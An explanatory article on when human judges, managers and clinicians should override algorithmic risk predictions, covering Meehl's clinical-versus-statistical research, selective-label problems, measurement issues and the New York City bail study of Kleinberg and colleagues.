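# Human overrides of algorithmic predictions in bail, hiring and medicine: what the evidence shows

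## What an override is and why people are allowed to make one

Courts, employers and hospitals use statistical formulas to predict such things as whether a defendant will return for trial, whether an applicant will last in the job, or whether a patient has a disease. In most of these places, a judge, manager or clinician reads the prediction and may decide against it. That person usually knows some things that the formula does not use. Social scientists have compared human and statistical predictions since the 1920s. More recently, economists have studied whether people who have seen the formula's prediction do better or worse when they depart from it.

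*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) reproduces a redacted example of the reports that bail judges read in one large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. The judge has to decide whether to release the defendant or keep them in jail until trial. On scales from 1 to 6, the report rates the defendant's risk of missing a court date at 5 and risk of a new arrest at 4. It recommends release, on condition that the defendant report in person to the pretrial services agency. The rest of the report favors a stricter decision. The defendant is homeless and charged with endangering the welfare of children. A pretrial services officer has noted a threat to a victim, a witness or the community, evidence of mental illness, and that the defendant is already on release for similar charges. The officer urges the judge to be stricter than the recommendation.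 Judges in this city generally decide from the report before the hearing, which lasts less than five minutes. Suppose the judge reads this report and orders detention.

That order is an override, a human decision that differs from the one the algorithm recommends. It is a harsh override, because detention is stricter than release. If the report had recommended detention and the judge had released the defendant, the override would have been lenient.

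The recommendation combines a risk score with a cutoff. The risk score is an estimate of how likely an outcome is, which a fixed rule computes from recorded facts. The rule in this city adds up points for factors such as age at first arrest, prior convictions and pending charges, to a maximum of 73 for missed court dates and 30 for new arrests. It then sorts each total into one of six bands, which the judge sees. The cutoff is a decision about which scores are too high for release. Here the designers put it between 5 and 6 on the new-arrest scale, so a 6 always produces a recommendation to detain, and anything lower produces a recommendation to release, with or without regular check-ins. Discretion is the permission to override. These judges may depart from the recommendation for any reason, and they did so in 18 percent of cases.

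### The decision and the predicted outcome

In bail, the predicted outcome is misconduct before the case ends, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely known American score, uses nine factors, all about age, the current charge and the criminal record. *How the PSA Works*, from APPR, the initiative that supports courts in using the tool, lists three predicted outcomes: failure to appear, new arrest, and new arrest for a violent offense. The *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, from the Superior Court and Probation Department of Calaveras County, California, gives people with the lowest new-arrest score a 91 percent likelihood of staying free of arrest and people with the highest score a 47 percent likelihood. A court that detained everyone with the highest score would therefore jail many people who would not have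 been arrested again. Such scores sort people by risk fairly well but leave a lot of uncertainty about any one person, which is part of why overriding them is tempting.

In hiring, a formula turns an applicant's test answers into a score that predicts how long the person would stay or how much they would produce. A manager then decides whom to hire, and can override the score by passing over a high-scoring applicant or hiring a low-scoring one.

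Medicine has two kinds of prediction. A diagnostic prediction is about whether a patient has a disease, and a later test can often show whether it was right. A treatment prediction is about whether a patient will benefit, as when a doctor decides whether to prescribe a blood thinner for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug, so researchers have to estimate the benefit by comparing groups of patients.

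### The broken leg

Those who design scores usually want people to be able to depart from them, because people may have information that the score leaves out. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* says that judges often know more about the person or the case than the PSA takes into account. For example, a person with no criminal record who is charged with a first-degree violent offense scores very low, and a court that used only the score might impose few conditions or none. APPR therefore avoids the word "recommendation" and calls the conditions "presumptive", meaning that the judge starts from them and may change them. For AI systems that the European Union classes as high-risk, the AI Act requires that the people overseeing them be able to disregard, override or reverse their output, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page.

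The classic statement of the argument comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Recht (2025) retells Meehl's example in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. A statistical table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90 percent of Fridays, but this Friday Glotz has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will lower the probability to nearly zero, while the table, which has no entry for broken legs, still gives 90 percent. Someone could add that entry, but the list of rare events that might keep a professor at home is endless, and most happen too seldom for anyone to estimate their effect from past records. A person can recognize such an event the first time it occurs.

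Meehl accepted that clinicians may have this ability, but he thought they should have to prove it. He wrote that once a clinician has made a definite guess, "we can check up on him actuarially", that is, count how often such guesses come true.

Suppose Glotz goes to the movies on 90 of 100 Fridays and has a broken leg on three of the other ten. Someone who follows the table and always predicts a trip to the movies is right 90 times. A friend who overrides that prediction only for the broken leg is right 93 times. If the friend also overrides it on ten other Fridays because Glotz looks tired, and looking tired has no connection with going out, about nine of those ten overrides will be wrong. The friend's total then drops to about 84, well below the table's 90. If both kinds of mistake count equally, overrides improve accuracy only when more than half of them are right. Because the odds that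 Glotz goes out are nine to one, a new fact justifies an override only if it is more than nine times as common on Fridays when he stays in as on Fridays when he goes out. A broken leg meets that test, but very few of the things people notice about each other do.

Recht generalizes this point. If predictions are graded by their average over many cases, the best prediction for a group of people with the same recorded facts depends only on how often the outcome occurs in that group, which can be found by counting. A person who uses the same facts but treats some members of the group differently can only do worse. Recht concludes that statistical rules win Meehl's contest almost by definition, provided that the possible outcomes are few, the facts are machine-readable, and the future resembles the past. The proof doesn't cover the broken leg, because that fact is outside the record. Only data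 can show whether real clinicians find enough broken legs to make up for the ones they imagine.

### The early comparisons

The first data came from a 1928 study of men paroled from Illinois prisons, in which the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored each man by counting how many of 21 factors were in his favor. By Recht's account, one of the 68 men with at least 16 favorable factors committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Prison psychiatrists had also made forecasts. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole and much worse at predicting failure, and that they made no definite prediction for a sizable share of the men.

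A 1943 study of college grades comes closer to the broken-leg question because the humans had far more information. Theodore Sarbin compared counselors at the University of Minnesota with an equation that used only high school rank and an aptitude test score. The counselors had both facts, plus further tests, an eight-page form filled out by the student, and an interview. The extra information gave them no visible advantage over the equation. The correlation between predicted and actual grades was 0.70 for the equation and 0.69 for the counselors among women, and 0.45 and 0.35 among men. The sample was only 162 students, and Meehl treated the difference as not significant in his book, though he and Grove later called the gap for men significant.

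One study in Meehl's book tested something very like an override. According to the excerpt in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, fourteen counselors forecast the grades of 543 entering students after interviews of 45 minutes to an hour. Eleven were less accurate than a two-variable equation, and the other three were more accurate, but not significantly so. Counselors who knew the equation's prediction when they made their forecasts still tended to be less accurate than the equation, a result of borderline significance. Seeing the prediction did help the weakest counselors, who then predicted as well as the good ones. In much later research too, people who see a score often predict better than they would without it, but less accurately than the score alone.

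Meehl counted 16 to 20 usable studies in 1954, depending on how strictly one chose them, and in all but one, statistical prediction was about as accurate as the clinicians or more accurate. William Grove and Meehl later reclassified the exception as a tie. By 1989, when Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed the field in *Science*, there were nearly 100 comparisons, with much the same results. The largest count, a meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues published in full in 2000, covers 136 studies of health and human behavior. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 of them (roughly 60 percent correct against 50), the two methods were about even in another 64, and the clinicians were more accurate in 8, which had no field or profession in common. A separate meta-analysis from 2006, which Recht also cites, favored statistics in 52 percent of 48 comparisons and clinicians in 10 percent,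 with 38 percent even.

In most of Grove's 136 studies, the clinician had all the information used in the formula and more, and the formula never had more information than the clinician. This is evidence against the idea that extra information alone makes clinicians more accurate than a formula. But in nearly half of the studies the two were about equally accurate, and most compared a clinician working alone with a formula working alone, so they do not show what happens when a person usually accepts the formula and occasionally overrides it. Averages can also hide differences between clinicians. Meehl wondered whether some clinicians were reliably better than the rest or only "momentarily luckiest", and thought that finding out would require studies that followed the same people over time.

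### What a person can add to a score

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, describes how a judge's prediction differs from an algorithm's. The algorithm's prediction, f(X), depends only on the recorded facts, X. The judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U represents case-specific facts that are not in the data, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo, and ε represents irrelevant influences such as fatigue. The judge also combines these inputs by a different function, g, and may give even the recorded facts too much or too little weight.

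Private information is whatever the person sees and the algorithm does not use, whether or not it helps to predict anything. In the bail case, the officer's note about a threat to a witness is private information. The note might be a "broken leg", a fact that should change the prediction, or a worrying detail that has little to do with whether this defendant will return to court.

Noise is variation in decisions that has no relation to the outcome. Angelova and colleagues give the example of a judge whose decisions shift with whether the local football team won that week. Noise makes some decisions harsher and others more lenient, but the resulting errors do not cancel out. If the score was correct for two defendants, a judge who goes against it by jailing one after a loss and releasing the other after a win has made two errors.

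Bias is consistent error in one direction. The fourteen counselors were mildly biased because they expected higher grades than the students earned. Bias does more harm when it affects a particular group, as when a judge consistently overestimates the risk of defendants of one race.

The same permission can allow all three. A rule that lets judges act on a credible threat to a witness also lets them act on a bad mood, and nobody can write one that allows only the first. This is why APPR, after explaining in its guide why judges need room to depart from the presumptive conditions, advises courts to limit when they do so. Otherwise, it warns, "exceptions may overshadow the rule".

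### Two senses of judgment

So far the argument has been about who predicts better. People also use the word "judgment" to mean deciding how much each possible outcome matters, and economists often use it only in this narrower sense.

Choosing a cutoff for detention requires a value judgment. Let B be the benefit of releasing a defendant before trial and C the harm if that defendant then misses court or gets arrested. If the probability of misconduct is p, release is worthwhile when p × C is less than B, or when p is less than B/C. A judge who considers misconduct four times as bad as release is good will therefore detain anyone whose risk is above 25 percent, while a judge who considers it twice as bad will use a cutoff of 50 percent. If a defendant has a 32 percent risk of a new arrest, which is what a score of 4 means in the Calaveras chart, the first judge will order detention and the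 second will order release, even though they agree about the risk. They can use statistics to estimate how many mistakes of each kind a cutoff will produce, but choosing which mistakes to prefer is a normative matter, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write of choosing a threshold. Similarly, a doctor and patient considering a blood thinner that prevents strokes but causes bleeding have to decide how much bleeding a prevented stroke is worth.

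An algorithmic recommendation already includes a judgment about how to weigh false positives against false negatives, because someone had to set the cutoff. A judge may therefore accept the prediction but override the recommendation because they would have set a different cutoff. Angelova and colleagues base their comparison on separating this motive from disagreement with the prediction itself. A judge who only wants a stricter cutoff will detain more people, but still in order of their scores. A judge who thinks the scores are wrong will change the order, jailing some defendants with a 3 while releasing others with a 5.

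A single decision isn't enough to tell which of these happened. The judge who detained the homeless defendant may have thought the true risk was higher than a 4, or may have accepted the 4 but been less willing than the designers to take that risk. Because the defendant was in jail, no one can know whether they would have returned to court.

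## Why it is hard to tell whether an override was right

Even if the court could learn what the homeless defendant would have done if released, that would not show whether detention was the right decision. A defendant with a 32 percent risk may well get arrested, but releasing them may still have been reasonable, because about two in three such people stay out of trouble. Researchers therefore evaluate overrides across many cases. They compare the people a judge released with the people the algorithm would have released to see which group had less misconduct. But some people in the second group were in jail, so researchers cannot observe what they would have done if released.

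### A different cutoff or a different ranking

Angelova and colleagues use a model similar to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's, but with a single symbol, V, for all the judge's private information, including useful facts and irrelevant cues. The judge uses V, the recorded facts X, the score and the recommendation to estimate the defendant's risk, and releases the defendant if that estimate is at or below the judge's own cutoff.

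A graph can separate judges who merely prefer a different cutoff from judges who rank defendants differently. The horizontal axis shows the share of defendants released, and the vertical axis shows the share of those released who then commit misconduct. As the algorithm's cutoff rises, it releases riskier people and the misconduct rate goes up, which produces a curve. A judge who ranks defendants as the algorithm does, but is stricter or more lenient, will be at a different point on that curve. A judge who ranks defendants better than the algorithm will be below the curve, and one who ranks them worse will be above it.

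Only the distance from the curve tests predictive skill. A judge's position along the curve reflects a value judgment, which outcome data can't show to be mistaken. Angelova and colleagues therefore measure the vertical distance:

ΔM = M(judge) − M(algorithm at the same release rate)

Here M is the misconduct rate among the people released. A positive ΔM means the judge's overrides made decisions less accurate on average, and a negative ΔM means they made decisions more accurate. The release rate has to be held fixed because a judge could follow the scores, release only the 60 percent of defendants with the lowest predicted risk, and have a lower misconduct rate than an algorithm that releases 84 percent.

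ΔM does not show why a judge did better or worse than the algorithm. Many scores are deliberately simple, and a points system only roughly approximates the best prediction possible from X. A judge might beat it without any private information, by weighting the criminal record more sensibly. ΔM is also an average, so a judge who is very good at recognizing real threats to witnesses but very bad at interpreting an out-of-state address could have a ΔM of zero. And it holds the judge's release rate fixed, although a judge who left the ranking to the algorithm might choose to release more or fewer people.

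The usual statistics about a score's accuracy are not enough to tell whether an override was right either. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) built a score for defendants in New York City and tested it on people whom judges had released. When a defendant who missed court was compared with one who did not, both picked at random, the one who missed court had the higher score about 71 percent of the time. Whether such a score could improve on judges' decisions depends on how well the judges already sort defendants. Even a weak score would help if they released people at random, but no score could help if they already sorted defendants perfectly into those above and below their cutoff.

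### A worked example

Suppose a judge decides 1,000 cases and releases 800 defendants, of whom 144 miss court or get arrested, a misconduct rate of 18 percent. A comparison at the same release rate uses the 800 defendants with the lowest risk scores. The judge released 720 of them, detained the other 80, and released 80 people with high scores instead.

| | Judge released | Judge detained |
|---|---|---|
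| Among the 800 lowest scores | 720 people, 104 offended | 80 people, outcome unknown |
| Among the 200 highest scores | 80 people, 40 offended | 120 people, outcome unknown |

The judge and the algorithm agree about the 720 people in one corner of the table and the 120 people in the opposite corner, so neither group affects the comparison. ΔM depends only on the judge's decision to release 80 high scorers and jail 80 low scorers instead. The high scorers offended at a rate of 50 percent. The exchange was still worth making if the low scorers would have offended at a higher rate, but nobody observed what they would have done because they were in jail.

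If x of those 80 would have offended, the algorithm's misconduct rate is (104 + x)/800 and ΔM is (40 − x)/800.

| Offenses by the 80 detained low scorers, if released | Algorithm's misconduct rate | ΔM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.0% | +5.0 points |
| 20 (a rate of 25%) | 15.5% | +2.5 points |
| 40 (a rate of 50%) | 18.0% | 0 |
| 80 | 23.0% | −5.0 points |

The same court records could therefore come from a judge who is much worse than the algorithm or one who is much better. If the true rate is 25 percent, the judge's overrides caused 20 more offenses without reducing the number of people in jail.

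Mistakes are also easier to see when the override was lenient. A mistaken release leads to an arrest or a missed court date, and possibly a newspaper story. After a harsh override, the defendant is in jail, so no one can observe whether they would have caused trouble if released. A judge who learns only from visible mistakes will tend to become stricter.

Even with complete outcomes, chance would make the result uncertain. In the example with a true rate of 25 percent, the expected difference is 20 offenses, and chance would typically move it by about six in either direction. For a judge with 100 cases, the expected difference would be two offenses, and chance would typically move it by almost as much. The 62 judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied averaged about 600 cases each. The researchers considered most estimates for individual judges too imprecise to rely on, so they estimated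 what share of the judges did better or worse than the algorithm.

### Selective labels

Machine-learning researchers call a recorded outcome a label, and labels are selective when an earlier decision determined who has one. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that in bail, this is a problem only when the algorithm would release someone whom the judge jailed, because there is no record of what that person would have done if released. When the algorithm would jail someone whom the judge released, researchers can look up what that person did and count the offenses that jail would have prevented.

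Other fields have the same problem. Banks observe repayment only by people they lent to, and employers observe performance only by people they hired. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a medical example, in which a doctor has routine measurements for every patient before anyone orders the test that would settle the diagnosis. Sometimes no later test exists. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies predictions about neurological recovery and includes patients whose recovery nobody could ever observe. It uses experts' guesses about what would have happened to those patients, and treats the guesses as informative but imperfect.

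A simple way to estimate the missing outcomes is to assume that detained people would have behaved like released people with similar recorded facts. In the worked example, 104 of the 720 released low scorers offended, or 14.4 percent. Applying that rate to the 80 detained low scorers gives about 12 offenses and a ΔM of +3.6 points. If their true rate is 25 percent, the correct figure is +2.5, so the estimate makes the judge look about 1.1 points worse than they are. Angelova and colleagues call this difference selection bias. It disappears only if, among low scorers, the judges' release decisions are unrelated to who would have offended.

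Kleinberg and colleagues use gang tattoos to show the danger of assuming that jailed defendants would have offended at the same rate as released defendants with identical records. In their example, judges can see the tattoos but the data do not record them, and judges never release a young defendant who has one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 young defendants have identical records. The judge jails the 30 with tattoos, 60 percent of whom would offend if released, and releases the other 70, of whom 10 percent offend. Applying the 10 percent rate to all 100 predicts 10 offenses if everyone were released, but the true number would be 25.

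Statisticians call the assumption behind the shortcut "missing at random". Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, define it as the condition that, among people with the same recorded attributes, whether an outcome was observed gives no further information about what it would be. In a study of overrides, this comes close to assuming the answer, because it implies that the judge's private information was useless, which is what the study is supposed to test. The assumption is easier to defend when researchers have recorded much of what the judge knew, including facts that the algorithm does not use.

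Kleinberg and colleagues also criticize the older comparisons of clinicians and formulas for largely ignoring selective labels. Burgess's Illinois study, for instance, had outcomes only for men who had been paroled, so it could not show whether a formula would have chosen better among all the prisoners.

Missing outcomes can distort the risk score itself, as well as any test of it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that earlier bail decisions hide some of the outcomes that risk tools are meant to predict. Suppose judges released people with a serious prior conviction only when they had strong private reasons to trust them. Those people would do well after release, and a score fitted to their records would give the conviction too little weight. Kleinberg and colleagues note that errors like this make the algorithm less accurate, so comparing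 it with judges will understate how much a better-trained algorithm could improve on their decisions.

The problem would remain if the algorithm made every decision. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* models a decision-maker who accepts everyone whose score passes a threshold and observes outcomes only for them. A court that released only low scorers in this way would have no outcomes for high scorers, so it could not check whether they were as dangerous as predicted. In the worked example, researchers can observe the 50 percent offending rate among released high scorers only because the judge overrode the algorithm.

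### Omitted payoffs

Now suppose that the outcomes are complete and the true rate among the 80 detained low scorers is 25 percent, so ΔM is +2.5 points. The judge may have misread the risk, or may have known that the 80 high scorers were riskier and released them anyway because most of them had jobs to keep or children at home. In the second case, the judge accepted 20 additional offenses for the sake of benefits that ΔM does not measure.

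Comparing a person's decisions with an algorithm's on a single outcome can mislead if the person also values other things. Kleinberg and colleagues call this omitted payoff bias and give the example of sentencing. A judge who sentences a convicted person may consider deterrence, retribution and remorse as well as the risk of another crime, so an algorithm that predicts that risk better than the judge might not choose better sentences. Hiring also has many aims besides the one that a test predicts, while medical diagnosis usually has fewer.

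Bail suits this kind of research because the law limits what judges may consider. In New York State, they may consider only the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges may consider only the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. If a judge there releases parents out of sympathy, ΔM still measures how well the judge did the job that the law prescribes, but it does not show that the judge predicted badly.

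A single misconduct rate can be too simple to capture even lawful aims. M counts a missed court date and a robbery equally. Suppose all 40 offenses by the released high scorers were missed court dates, while the 20 offenses that detention prevented would have been robberies. Most people would think the judge had done well, yet ΔM would still be +2.5 points.

Researchers can test for some of these aims, but only those that correspond to something in the data. They recalculate ΔM using only violent arrests, or weight each offense by its estimated cost to society, to see whether judges care more about serious crimes. They also repeat the comparison within groups defined by race, age or type of charge, to see whether judges favor certain defendants. A judge who is only more lenient toward young people should still rank young defendants well against one another. If the judge also does worse than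 the algorithm within each group, favoring one of those groups cannot fully explain the gap.

### Mismeasured outcomes

The recorded outcome can also differ from the one that matters. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but their records show who was arrested. Health systems often want to find the patients with the greatest medical need, but their records show what each patient's care cost. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, call the resulting error label bias.

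Zanger-Tishler and colleagues describe two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. They suppose that where people live has little effect on whether they commit crimes but a large effect on whether the police catch them. The person in the heavily policed neighborhood then probably committed fewer crimes to get the same record, and so is less likely to commit one in the future. But that person may still be more likely to be arrested again, because the neighborhood is still heavily policed. Adding the neighborhood to a score will then improve its predictions of arrest and worsen its predictions of crime. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this result for predictions that are linear in the added fact. If, given the facts already in the score, the added fact is correlated with arrest in one direction and with crime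 in the other, leaving it out gives better predictions of crime.

The policing effect in this example is realistic. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research that used the movement of mobile phones to estimate how much people speed in different neighborhoods. It found that the number of speeding tickets varied between neighborhoods even after adjusting for differences in speeding. No such independent measure exists for crime in general, so when Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested their argument on the records of 25,918 felony arrests, they had to simulate who committed further crimes.

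A judge who knows how the police work in each part of the city may treat an arrest record from a heavily policed neighborhood as weaker evidence and release the defendant. That judge may be right about crime and still do badly on a measure based on arrests. A judge who shares the biases of the police could do well on the same measure. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi recommend placing more confidence in studies that use missed court dates, which depend less on how many police officers are on the street.

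The judge's decision can be hard to measure too. A New York judge who sets a bail amount is predicting both how risky the defendant is and whether the defendant can pay. If the judge expects payment and the defendant can't raise the money, the data show a detention that the judge did not intend. Kleinberg and colleagues, like Angelova and colleagues, reduce the judge's choice to release or detain. Some overrides that look harsh in such data may therefore be cases where the judge overestimated what the defendant could pay.

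*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) examines judges' choices between cash bail and release without a deposit in Dane County, Wisconsin. The researchers judge whether each decision was correct by what the defendant would do if released without a deposit. If the defendant would be arrested again, imposing cash bail counts as correct, even when it prevents nothing because the defendant pays, goes free and is arrested anyway. The researchers acknowledge that the right decision may depend on what would happen under both options, but studying that would require stronger assumptions.

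### How researchers deal with the missing outcomes

The methods below address selective labels. They don't remove the problems of omitted payoffs or mismeasured outcomes, which need separate checks.

Researchers can avoid guessing by reporting bounds, the lowest and highest values of ΔM that fit the data. With no assumptions about detained people, the bounds are often too wide to be useful. Angelova and colleagues found that 98 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm if none of the detained defendants would have offended, and that no judges did worse if all of them would have.

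Narrower bounds require an assumed limit on how much the detained differ from the released. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops methods for calculating such bounds and recommends basing the limit on knowledge of the particular field. In the worked example, suppose the 80 detained low scorers were at least as likely to offend as the released low scorers, but no more than twice as likely. ΔM would then be between +2.1 and +3.6 points. The judge would have done better than the algorithm only if the detained were about three and a half times as likely to offend. A reader who finds that implausible can conclude that the overrides did harm, without knowing the exact rate. Even the widest bounds are sometimes enough to compare two rules. Liu and colleagues show that, for certain measures of accuracy and fairness, one can sometimes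 find a rule that is more accurate than an existing algorithm for each of two groups, and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

Another approach compares lenient judges with stricter ones. If one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and another releases 80, researchers can start with the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes they know, and remove the ten to whom the algorithm gives the highest risk scores. They then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the stricter judge released. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) calls this contraction. Researchers don't have to guess how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, but they do need quasi-random assignment, meaning that a rota or shift schedule gives the judges similar mixes of cases. The version that Kleinberg and colleagues use also assumes that, among defendants with similar scores, those whom lenient judges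 release are on average as risky as those whom stricter judges release. If lenient judges were unusually good at using private information, some of the algorithm's apparent success would be due to their skill.

Extrapolation uses the same differences between judges to estimate the missing rate. Among defendants with low scores, some judges release nearly everyone and others release fewer. Researchers plot each judge's misconduct rate against the share released, fit a line, and extend it to a release rate of 100 percent, where no outcome would be missing. This also requires quasi-random assignment, and it assumes that the pattern among the judges continues up to full release. The assumption is safer when several judges already release almost everyone in the group.

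Finally, researchers can randomize whether judges see the score. This tests whether judges make fewer errors with the score than without it, which is a slightly different question from whether a given override was right. Suppose judges decide 1,000 cases without the score and release 656 people who do not offend, and decide another 1,000 with the score and release 670 such people. Because cases were assigned at random, both groups contain about the same number of people who would not offend if released. That number is unknown, but it cancels out of the comparison, so judges with the score must have detained about 14 fewer of these people. Researchers can compare wrongful releases directly by counting the released people who offend. To decide whether the score helped overall, someone must still judge how bad a wrongful detention is compared with a wrongful release. *Triage Score* (2026) extends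 this design so that researchers can compare decisions under several sets of values.

Ben-Michael and colleagues list what researchers must assume, besides proper randomization, in a trial that randomizes whether judges see an algorithm's score. Showing the judge the score must affect the defendant's behavior only through the judge's decision. This assumption would fail if the judge announced the score and the defendant reacted to it. Seeing the score in one case must also not change how the judge decides other cases. Even if these assumptions hold, researchers cannot tell exactly how the algorithm would have done alone, because the judges still made every decision. When a judge imposed bail on someone the algorithm would have released without it, researchers don't know what would have happened had the judge done the same, so they can only calculate bounds on the algorithm's performance.

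## Past decisions compared with what an algorithm would have chosen

Some studies compare past decisions with those an algorithm would have made. Researchers build a new score from facts available at the time and work out whom it would have selected. Where judges or doctors departed from the score's ranking, they made the same choices as someone overriding it, although they never saw the score. The outcomes can show whether they had good reason to make those choices.

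### New York City's bail decisions

The best-known study of this kind, by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), covers 758,027 arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013 that led to a decision about pretrial release. Judges released nearly three-quarters of the defendants, and about 15 percent of those released missed a court date. The judges had a recommendation from a short checklist, but not the score that the researchers built later.

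The new score uses gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts defendants with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they have missed court before, and gives the same estimate to everyone who reaches the same branch. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence, each correcting errors of the trees before it. This method can find combinations that a points system would miss. For example, a missed court date might be a bad sign in a 19-year-old but mean little in a 50-year-old with a long clean record since. The researchers gave the algorithm each defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race or sex. They built the score from one set of cases and tested it on another.

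The study uses "crime" as shorthand for whatever misconduct the score predicts. In the main New York results, that is a missed court date.

Judges released 48.5 percent of the defendants ranked in the riskiest 1 percent by the new score. Of those released, 56.3 percent missed court, nearly four times the average rate. Police arrested 62.7 percent of them again, and 4.8 percent were arrested for murder, rape or robbery. These are recorded outcomes, so they do not depend on guesses about how jailed defendants would have behaved. If the judges had used private information to pick out the safe members of this group, the people they released should have done much better.

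These figures alone do not prove that the judges predicted badly. The half they jailed might have been even more dangerous, and a judge who valued liberty very highly could knowingly release someone with a 56 percent risk. But such a judge would have little reason to jail anyone with a much lower risk.

### Whom the stricter judges jailed

To find out whether judges had merely chosen different cutoffs, the researchers compared lenient judges with stricter ones who worked in the same places at similar times and so saw similar defendants. The release rates of the most lenient and least lenient fifths of judges differed by nearly 25 percentage points, as Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, note. (Both also worked on the New York study.)

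The additional people whom the stricter judges jailed came from the whole range of predicted risk. If these judges had ranked defendants as the score did, the additional people would have been the riskiest of those whom lenient judges released. The stricter judges did reduce misconduct, but Kleinberg and colleagues estimate that they could have achieved the same reduction with only 48 percent as many additional detentions if they had chosen the additional people in order of risk, starting with the highest predicted risk. With the same number of additional detentions, the reduction could have been 76 percent larger.

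This comparison assumes that people with the same score are equally risky whether a lenient or a stricter judge released them. The assumption would fail if stricter judges could tell which people with middling scores were dangerous and jailed them first, because those they still released would be safer than the people with similar scores whom lenient judges released. The researchers checked whether defendants with similar predicted risk misbehaved at similar rates after different judges released them, and found no sign of a difference large enough to explain their results.

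The test can detect private information only if stricter judges use it and lenient judges do not. If every judge recognizes the same alarming fact and jails every defendant it applies to, none of those defendants are released, and comparing judges provides no evidence about them.

### The simulated gains

The study's most quoted figures come from a simulation in which the algorithm makes every decision. It ranks all defendants by predicted risk and jails the riskiest until it reaches a chosen number. Kleinberg and colleagues report that crime would fall by up to 24.7 percent if the algorithm jailed as many people as the judges did. Measured by missed court dates, that is a fall from about 11 per 100 defendants to between 8 and 9. Alternatively, the algorithm could jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people while keeping crime at the same level.

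Both figures depend on estimates of how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, which the researchers based on released people with similar records. The second figure depends on these estimates most, because jailing 42 percent fewer people means releasing many defendants whom a judge had decided to hold. Comparing lenient and stricter judges supports the claim that judges rank defendants badly, but it cannot confirm a gain of this size, because some defendants would have gone to jail whichever judge they had.

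Kleinberg and colleagues also checked whether judges had accepted more missed court dates to prevent something worse, such as violent crime. That can't explain the gap, because every category of crime fell in the simulation, including violent crime.

The racial results depend on how the algorithm is used. Black and Hispanic defendants made up about 82 percent of all defendants and 89 percent of those whom the judges jailed. With no constraint, the algorithm would have raised their share of those jailed slightly, to 90 percent. If required to release the same share of each racial group, it would have lowered that share to 82 percent and still reduced crime by 23 percent, keeping most of the gain. This version needs a different cutoff for each group, which American law may not allow. It still shows that judges were not giving up accuracy for the sake of racial equality, since the algorithm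 could improve on their decisions in both respects.

The researchers repeated the exercise with 151,461 felony defendants in 40 large urban counties across the United States. The estimated gains were smaller: about 19 percent less crime or 25 percent fewer people in jail. These data do not identify the judge in each case, so they could not use differences in leniency between judges to check the estimates.

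### The predicted judge

A score may do better than judges because it makes better use of the recorded facts, or because it avoids mistakes that judges make when they respond to something outside the record. To separate these explanations, Kleinberg and colleagues built a second algorithm, called the predicted judge, that predicts what a judge will do.

1. The algorithm receives the recorded facts about each defendant and the judge's decision to release or detain. It receives no information about what any defendant did later.
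2. From these it estimates how likely a judge is to release a person with a given record.
3. The researchers rank defendants by this probability and release those at the top of the list, stopping when they have released as many people as the real judges did.
4. They compare misconduct among the people on this list with misconduct among the people whom the judges released.

The predicted judge did much better than the real ones, even though everything in the model came from the judges. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 100 defendants have short criminal records and 100 have long ones, and that 10 of the first group and 40 of the second would offend if released. Judges release 80 of the first group and 40 of the second. If their choices within each group are unrelated to who would offend, the 120 people they release commit about 24 offenses. The model learns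 only that judges release people with short records more often. If it also releases 120 people, it chooses all 100 with short records and 20 with long ones, who together commit about 18 offenses.

If the judges chose their exceptions well, they would do better than the model. Suppose the 20 people they jailed from the first group included eight of its ten potential offenders, and the 40 they released from the second group included only six. The 120 people the judges released would then commit eight offenses, while the model's 120 would still commit about 18. The comparison therefore tests whether the judges' exceptions reduced crime. In New York, the exceptions did more harm than good, and Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that judges treat uninformative details as if they predicted crime.

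Psychologists had found the same effect decades earlier. They called it judgmental bootstrapping, because a model of people's judgments can improve on those judgments. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg published a study of 29 clinicians who had judged from personality-test results whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a simple equation to each clinician's judgments. The equations were generally more accurate than the clinicians, because an equation always gives the same answer for the same test results.

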